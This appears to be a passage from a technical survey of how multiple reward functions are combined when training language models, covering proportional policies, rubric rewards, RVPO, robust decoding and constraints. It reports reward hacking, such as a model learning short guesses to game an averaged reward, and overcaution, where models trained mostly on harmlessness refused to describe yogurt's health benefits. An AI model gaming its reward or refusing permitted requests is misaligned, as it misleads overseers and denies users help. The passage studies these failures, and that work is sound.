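Few developers have several human ratings for every answer. As a substitute, Zou and colleagues measure how much a reward model's score changes when they reword an answer. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after controlling for mean reward and length. It identified 64 of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement. That is good enough to decide which prompts need human review, but a reward model's sensitivity to wording does not measure what different people want.

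### Proportional policies

All these methods look for the policy with the best combined score. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that the mix of answers should instead reflect the mix of preferences in the population. Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Standard training without a penalty for moving away from the starting model produces a policy that always gives the first answer, and a shift of two percentage points would make it always give the second. A proportional policy would give the first answer about 51% of the time.

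No coherent operator can produce such a policy in the following simple case. Suppose each person scores 1 for their preferred answer and 0 for the other, and the policy gives the majority's answer with probability $p$. The majority's expected score is $p$ and the minority's is $1-p$. A coherent operator's rating is linear in $p$ on either side of one half, so unless there is a tie, the best $p$ is 0, one half or 1. For CVaR, the best $p$ is 1 if the tail share is more than twice the minority's share of the population, and one half if the tail share is less than that.

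| Operator | Majority of 51% | Majority of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, tail share 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| CVaR, tail share 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nash welfare | 0.51 | 0.9 |

The minimum gives a tenth of the people as much influence as the other nine tenths. Maximizing Nash welfare, the product of everyone's scores, gives exactly proportional influence, because the product is highest when $p$ equals the majority's share. Maximizing a welfare function can therefore produce proportionality, at least with two answers and equally strong preferences.

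With more answers, pairwise comparisons aren't enough to determine how many people put each answer first. Suppose half of the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. The annotators then split equally on every pair. The same is true if half of them rank the answers B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. But nobody puts B first in the first case, and half of the annotators do in the second.

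Kim, Zhang and colleagues instead use an upper limit on the share of people who put each answer first. This limit is the share who prefer the answer in its least successful comparison with another answer. The policy chooses each answer with a probability proportional to its limit. For example, suppose 50% of people rank the answers A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A and 20% rank them C, B, A. The limits are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, so the probabilities are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.17, while the shares of people who put each answer first are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each answer's probability is at least 83% of the share who put it first.

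The method also limits what people can gain by lying. A group with a share $w$ of the population can't raise the probability of its favourite above $(1+w)/2$, which is 55% for a tenth of the population. This is a worst case, and the gains in the experiments were far smaller.

Proportionality reduces majority approval. One test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Ordinary training picked films that people preferred to a random one 78% of the time, but it never picked some films that people ranked first. The proportional policy gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, and people preferred its choices to a random film 60% of the time. A setting in the method allows compromises between proportionality and majority approval. In a test with the language model Qwen2.5-3B and ordinary instructions, the differences were much smaller, partly because another model had to judge which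 group each answer suited.

The proportionality axiom depends only on people's first choices. If 1% of people rank an answer first and the other 99% think it dangerous, the axiom still requires the policy to give that answer some probability. A policy can also produce the right overall mix of answers without giving each user the kind they want.

### Calibrated sets of reward functions

A developer can keep several reward functions and train a policy for each, instead of training one policy that randomises. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern and colleagues propose a test for such a set, *pairwise calibration*. For every pair of answers, the weighted share of reward functions that prefer the first should match the share of annotators who do. If 30% of annotators prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, reward functions with 30% of the total weight should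 do the same. The developer doesn't need to know which annotator made which choice or to define groups in advance.

Calibration preserves a disagreement that any merged reward would hide, but it doesn't fully determine the population's structure. In the example where every pair of answers splits the annotators equally, a set of reward functions with the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A is perfectly calibrated. A set with the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B is too, but only this second set ever leads to answer B.

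Both alternatives work best when different people can receive different answers. A chatbot can give one user a blunt reply and another a gentle one, so both can get what they prefer. But a reservoir has only one water level at a time for everyone around it. Alternating between levels in proportion to support could flood the shore in some years and ruin the harvest in others. Shared decisions like this still require someone to choose how to weigh the farmers' losses against the residents'.

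## When the reward functions are criteria of one task

A language model's answer can be correct but unsafe, or safe but badly formatted. Developers often grade answers with a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria in ordinary language. A second language model, the judge, marks each criterion, and a formula combines the marks into one reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares a weighted average of separate pass-or-fail marks with a single overall score from a judge that sees the whole checklist.

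### How an average hides a failure

Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for warning about a dangerous drug interaction and 1 point for each of six lesser criteria, such as clear wording. An answer that meets all six lesser criteria but omits the warning gets 6 of the 11 points, or 0.55. An answer that gives only the warning gets 0.45. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that a learner can exploit such a rubric by meeting easier criteria to make up for a missed critical one.

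A larger weight on the warning would fix this example, but weights don't always have the effect they seem to. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that a judge giving graded scores may separate good answers from bad ones more widely on some criteria than on others. If meeting one criterion raises its score from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another raises its score from 0.4 to 0.6, the first criterion counts four times as much under equal weights.

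The minimum is too coarse for pass-or-fail marks, because it gives 0 to any answer that fails even one criterion. If the criteria have equal weights, the mean, the minimum and CVaR all depend only on the number of passes. They never rank two answers in opposite orders, though one may tie answers that another separates, and the gaps between scores may differ in size. Reversing the order of two answers requires unequal weights, graded marks or rescaled criteria.

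### RVPO

Montero and colleagues rescale the criteria and then apply a soft minimum. Their starting point is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method that samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, sets how strongly training makes an answer more or less likely. A variant called GDPO standardises each criterion separately and averages the standardised scores $Z_1, \dots, Z_M$. RVPO, short for Reward-Variance Policy Optimization, replaces this average with the soft minimum of the scores, which is the number $A$ that solves

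$$e^{-kA} = \frac{e^{-kZ_1} + \dots + e^{-kZ_M}}{M}.$$

A larger $k$ brings $A$ closer to the lowest score. To see the link with variance, write $Z_j = \bar{Z} + \delta_j$, where $\bar{Z}$ is the answer's mean across criteria. The deviations $\delta_j$ sum to zero, so for small $k\delta_j$ the average of $e^{-k\delta_j}$ is about $1 + k^2\sigma^2/2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance across criteria. Taking the logarithm gives

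$$A \approx \bar{Z} - \frac{k}{2}\sigma^2.$$

For an answer with standardised scores of 1 and −1, the soft minimum is −0.24 at $k = 0.5$ and the approximation gives −0.25. At $k = 2$ the soft minimum is −0.66 and the approximation gives −1, so the approximation is much less accurate. In the medical experiments, $k$ rose from 0.5 to 2 during training.

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 20,000 medical prompts, using up to 17 reward signals per prompt. They tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions, each with its own rubric. The table shows the largest model's scores, averaged over five training runs.

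| Rule | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| RVPO | 0.254 | 0.217 |
| Minimum of standardised scores | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Judge's single overall score | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Weighted sum of raw marks | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| Mean of standardised scores (GDPO) | 0.207 | 0.042 |

RVPO's lead over GDPO, 0.254 against 0.207, is about three times its standard error. RVPO's lead over the minimum could easily be chance. The weighted sum also beat GDPO, so part of GDPO's deficit may come from standardising rather than averaging. With 3 billion parameters, RVPO and GDPO had almost the same best score (0.180 and 0.178). RVPO's benefit is clearer at the end of training, when both averaging methods had lost most of their score at 14 billion parameters.

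The results also depend on tuning. Montero and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint by its HealthBench score and chose the schedule for $k$ on the same benchmark with the 7-billion-parameter model. The run they used to choose the schedule had a final score of 0.204, but the average over five runs was 0.152. Other schedules gave final scores as low as zero.

Standardising also cancels any weights a designer applies beforehand, because a criterion worth 1 point and one worth 0.3 points end up on the same scale. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, Montero and colleagues applied the weights after standardising and then averaged the weighted rewards. The final score was 0.213, about the same as RVPO's 0.204, also from a single run. Weighting criteria by importance may therefore bring some of the same benefit as a soft minimum.

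The soft minimum doesn't necessarily favour answers that pass the hardest criterion. Suppose 80% of the sampled answers pass an easy criterion and 20% pass a hard one. After standardising, passing the easy criterion scores 0.5 and failing it scores −2, while passing the hard criterion scores 2 and failing it scores −0.5. An answer that passes only the hard criterion and an answer that passes only the easy one both have a mean of 0, but at $k = 2$ their soft minimums are −1.65 and −0.22 respectively. RVPO therefore ranks the second answer higher, because the soft minimum mainly penalises failures on criteria that most other answers pass.

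This may explain what happened when Montero and colleagues randomized the marks at one checklist position. They chose the position with the weakest marks, which had received 0.92 times an equal share of the weight under the minimum. With random marks, its share rose to 2.10 times an equal share under the minimum and 1.19 times under RVPO. HealthBench scores changed by less than 0.01, so the extra weight did no visible harm in this test.

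RVPO made less difference elsewhere. It was about as accurate as GDPO on 198 graduate-level science questions and on a tool-calling benchmark with two training rewards, although it learned the required tool-calling format faster.

### The worst case while the model is writing

A developer can also apply the minimum without retraining the model. Son, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, choose each part of an answer by a game between the policy and the weights. Their method, Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), uses a value function $V_g(z)$ for each criterion $g$, which predicts the final reward if the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ completes the answer after continuation $z$. At each step it solves

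$$\max_\pi \min_w\; \lambda\sum_g w_g\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}[V_g(z)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $w$ may be any weighting and a larger $\lambda$ lets the policy move further from the original model. For fixed weights, the best policy multiplies each continuation's original probability by $e^{\lambda\sum_g w_gV_g(z)}$ and rescales. Substituting this policy leaves a convex problem with one variable per criterion:

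$$w^* = \arg\min_w\, \log \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{\lambda\sum_g w_gV_g(z)}\right].$$

To save time, the practical version samples several blocks of text and keeps the one with the highest weighted value under the least favourable weights. Son and colleagues report that this version's answers beat the original model's more than 57% of the time on the UltraFeedback dataset and more than 70% of the time on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

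The game averages over continuations before taking the minimum, so it can favour text that does well on one criterion and badly on another. Suppose three equally likely blocks have values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for correctness and safety. By symmetry, the least favourable weights are one half each, so the first two blocks score 0.5 and the balanced one scores 0.4. RMOD would keep one of the first two, even though a user who receives a single answer gets no benefit from the other. Later blocks might still supply the missing correctness or safety.

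### When the operator can change the result

In an early comparison of operators for language models, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) found that the choice of operator hardly mattered. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of answers on 12 principles, such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy, and Williams trained a separate preference model for each one. The seven operators were a weighted sum, the minimum, a softened minimum, the mean minus a variance penalty, the lower-third quantile, the median and the geometric mean.

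GPT-4-Turbo judged that all seven operators produced a better GPT-2-medium model than training on a single preference model did. The differences between the operators were indistinguishable from noise. Several of the principles were fairly strongly correlated, so the choice of operator could make less difference. GPT-4-Turbo also compared answers only on overall quality, so the test could have missed a serious failure on one principle.

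Measures of conflict help to show where the choice of operator matters. A coherent operator returns a weighted average of the standardised scores, so the advantage is positive if all the scores are positive and negative if all are negative. The choice of operator can affect whether training encourages or discourages an answer only if the scores have opposing signs. For scores of 2 and −1, the mean is 0.5 and the minimum is −1.

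In *GD2PO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked the share of answers with opposing signs during training. In tool calling, the share often fell as training went on, though on some models it peaked late. It persisted more when the rewards were helpfulness and safety. Their method discards either answers with opposing signs or answers whose positive and negative scores mostly cancel. With two tool-calling rewards, discarding every answer with opposing signs raised accuracy by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points over the best alternative, a gain smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Discarding these answers also means that the model learns nothing from an answer that is correct but unsafe.

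Lee and colleagues used rank agreement to measure conflict across a whole set of answers, and found much less between summary quality and faithfulness than between harmlessness and helpfulness. When they used a different reward model for summary quality, their adjustable model gave nearly identical answers whatever weights they requested. Even models trained separately for each weighting differed only slightly. Since the optimum of any coherent operator is also optimal for some fixed weighting, changing the operator would have made little difference in that case.

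A measurement taken before training can still be misleading. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, paired helpfulness with other criteria and trained models at several weightings of each pair. In data with human ratings, the more helpful answer was the less correct one in only 2.7% of answer pairs, and training improved both helpfulness and correctness at every weighting. The more helpful answer was the longer one in 77% of answer pairs, and training with the standard length limit never improved both helpfulness and brevity.

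In data rated by GPT-4, helpfulness correlated at 0.81 to 0.88 with honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but no weighting improved both criteria in any pair. The trained models had started to write long, repetitive answers, some averaging about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The criteria had conflicted little on the original model's answers, but training had moved the models far from those answers.

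### When the easiest criterion takes over

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, give a formula for whether a criterion will improve. Suppose a small training step multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by $e^{\eta s(y)}$ and rescales, where $s$ is the combined reward and $\eta$ is the step size. The expected mark on criterion $m$ then changes by

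$$\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) + O(\eta^2).$$

A criterion improves if answers with a higher combined reward tend to score higher on it. For example, suppose a fifth of the answers are correct but neither concise nor clear, half are concise and clear but incorrect, and the rest meet none of the three criteria. With equal weights, the correct answers get a combined reward of 1/3 and the concise, clear ones get 2/3. The covariance between correctness and the combined reward is −0.013, so correctness falls as the combined reward rises.

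Lu and Jiang compared nine training methods, including a weighted sum, a smoothed worst-case rule, MGDA and a constraint method, on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the methods improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B, with the same training procedure, only the weighted sum showed this trade-off. The starting model therefore mattered at least as much as the operator. Raising a criterion's weight whenever its covariance became too low increased final accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.358 to 0.435, but didn't fully prevent the decline.

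In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (October 2026) showed that combining rewards can cause a failure even when each reward measures something worthwhile. They trained models on mathematics with one reward for correctness and another for answers under 200 tokens. In a second test, the extra reward was for negative final answers, to imitate a flawed grader. The table gives the share of problems each model solved in at least one of four attempts, with Qwen3-1.7B first and Qwen3-4B second in each cell.

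| Training rule | With brevity reward | With negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 / 0.634 | 0.481 / 0.634 |
| Average | 0.138 / 0.220 | 0.026 / 0.041 |
| 90% correctness, 10% extra reward | 0.202 / 0.213 | 0.040 / 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.142 / 0.219 | 0.387 / 0.051 |
| Constraint method | 0.140 / 0.222 | 0.035 / 0.040 |
| Extra reward only if correct | 0.453 / 0.581 | 0.494 / 0.632 |

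When trained on the average of the reward functions, the smaller model learned to give nine-token guesses, which were right about 12% of the time and earned an average reward of about 0.56. A model that solved every problem but used more than 200 tokens each time would have earned only 0.5, so the guesses were better by the chosen rule.

Li and colleagues prove a more general result in a simplified model with two pass-or-fail rewards. One action always earns the easy reward, and the other earns the hard reward only some of the time. Any monotone rule that is symmetric in the two rewards and gives some credit for earning just one of them gives the easy action a higher expected reward. GRPO's average update then converges on the easy action, even if the learner initially chooses the other more often.

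A small weight on brevity doesn't reliably help, partly because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and only one is short, the short answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, about 2.65, whether brevity has a weight of 0.1 or 0.001. Li and colleagues also tested a version of GRPO without this division, but only with equal weights, so it's unclear whether small weights would work better in that version.

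The minimum gives credit only to answers that earn both rewards, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It failed in the brevity test because training optimised it poorly. Training on the minimum is meant to maximise the share of answers that are both correct and short, but training with the last rule in the table produced a larger share: 16.4% compared with about 12.5% for the smaller model, and 33.2% compared with 20.5% for the larger one.

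That rule is called *Trust-Anchored Gating*. A wrong answer gets 0, a correct answer gets 0.5, and a correct answer that also earns the extra reward gets 1. To decide which reward should control the others, Li and colleagues briefly trained a model on each reward alone and picked the reward that changed the model least. This procedure selected correctness in every test, but they acknowledge that a small change does not prove that a reward is trustworthy. The method also assumes that only one criterion has priority.

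### When to use a constraint

A hard constraint suits a criterion that has a clear threshold, if no other quality can make up for missing it. For example, a program that reads a model's output may reject any invalid file, however good its contents, and once a file is valid, there is nothing further to improve on that criterion. Clarity and completeness usually come in degrees, so an operator suits them better.

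One form of constraint is a veto on individual answers. *CARE* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer violates any of the criteria added to prevent reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) does the same if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. On pass-or-fail marks, a veto over a weighted average is itself a coherent operator. If $g$ is 1 when an answer passes every required criterion and 0 otherwise, then

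$$g\sum_j w_jR_j = \sum_j w_j\min(R_j, g),$$

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. What distinguishes this operator from the ordinary minimum or CVaR is that it treats required and optional criteria differently.

Vetoes work badly if the model rarely passes them. With a pass rate of 1% and 16 answers per prompt, about 85% of groups contain no passing answer. Every reward in such a group is zero, so the model learns nothing from it. Vetoes also need reliable judges. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good answers on each of ten required criteria, and its errors are independent, the veto rejects 40% of answers that meet all ten.

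A developer can instead limit how often failures occur, for example by requiring 99% of answers to be safe. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) recommends separate rewards for safety and helpfulness with constrained optimisation. Such a limit is suitable when occasional failures are tolerable, but a 1% failure rate may be far too high for dangerous medical advice. A common training method raises the weight on a constraint while the model violates it and lowers the weight once the model meets it. The version that Li and colleagues tested collapsed in all four cases in the table, so training can fail even when the constraint is sensible.

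Neither form fixes a badly measured criterion. When Lee and colleagues put most of the weight on harmlessness, some models refused to describe the health benefits of yogurt, and the harmlessness reward model gave such refusals high scores. A safety veto based on that reward model would have accepted those refusals.

### CVaR over criteria

None of these language-model studies tested CVaR over criteria under that name. The closest operators they tested were as follows.

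| Study | Related operators across criteria |
|---|---|
| Montero and colleagues | Soft minimum, minimum, mean minus variance |
| Son and colleagues | Minimum of expected values |
| Williams | Minimum, softened minimum, lower-third quantile |
| Lu and Jiang | Smoothed worst case |
| Li and colleagues | Minimum, gated reward |

Liu and colleagues' method for adjusting caution uses CVaR, but over sampled answers under a single reward function. Outside language models, Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner use CVaR to combine the requirements on a drug molecule.

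Williams's lower-third quantile also differs from CVaR, because it ignores how low the scores below it are. With 12 scores, it is roughly the fourth lowest. If that score is 5, the quantile is 5 whether the three below it are all 4 or all 0. CVaR with a tail share of one third would be 4.25 in the first case and 1.25 in the second.

With two pass-or-fail criteria, however, the gated reward is equivalent to a CVaR. If correctness has a prior weight of 2/3, brevity has 1/3 and the tail share is 2/3, the largest possible weights are 1 for correctness and 1/2 for brevity. A short wrong answer then gets 0, a long correct answer gets 0.5 and a short correct answer gets 1, the same as under gating.

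With equal prior weights, CVaR would probably have failed in the same tests. At a tail share $\alpha$ above one half, it gives a reward of $1 - 1/(2\alpha)$ for meeting either criterion alone, so the theorem about the easier reward applies. At one half or below, CVaR equals the minimum, which did badly in most of the tests. For criteria like these, choosing which one has priority matters more than choosing the exact tail share.
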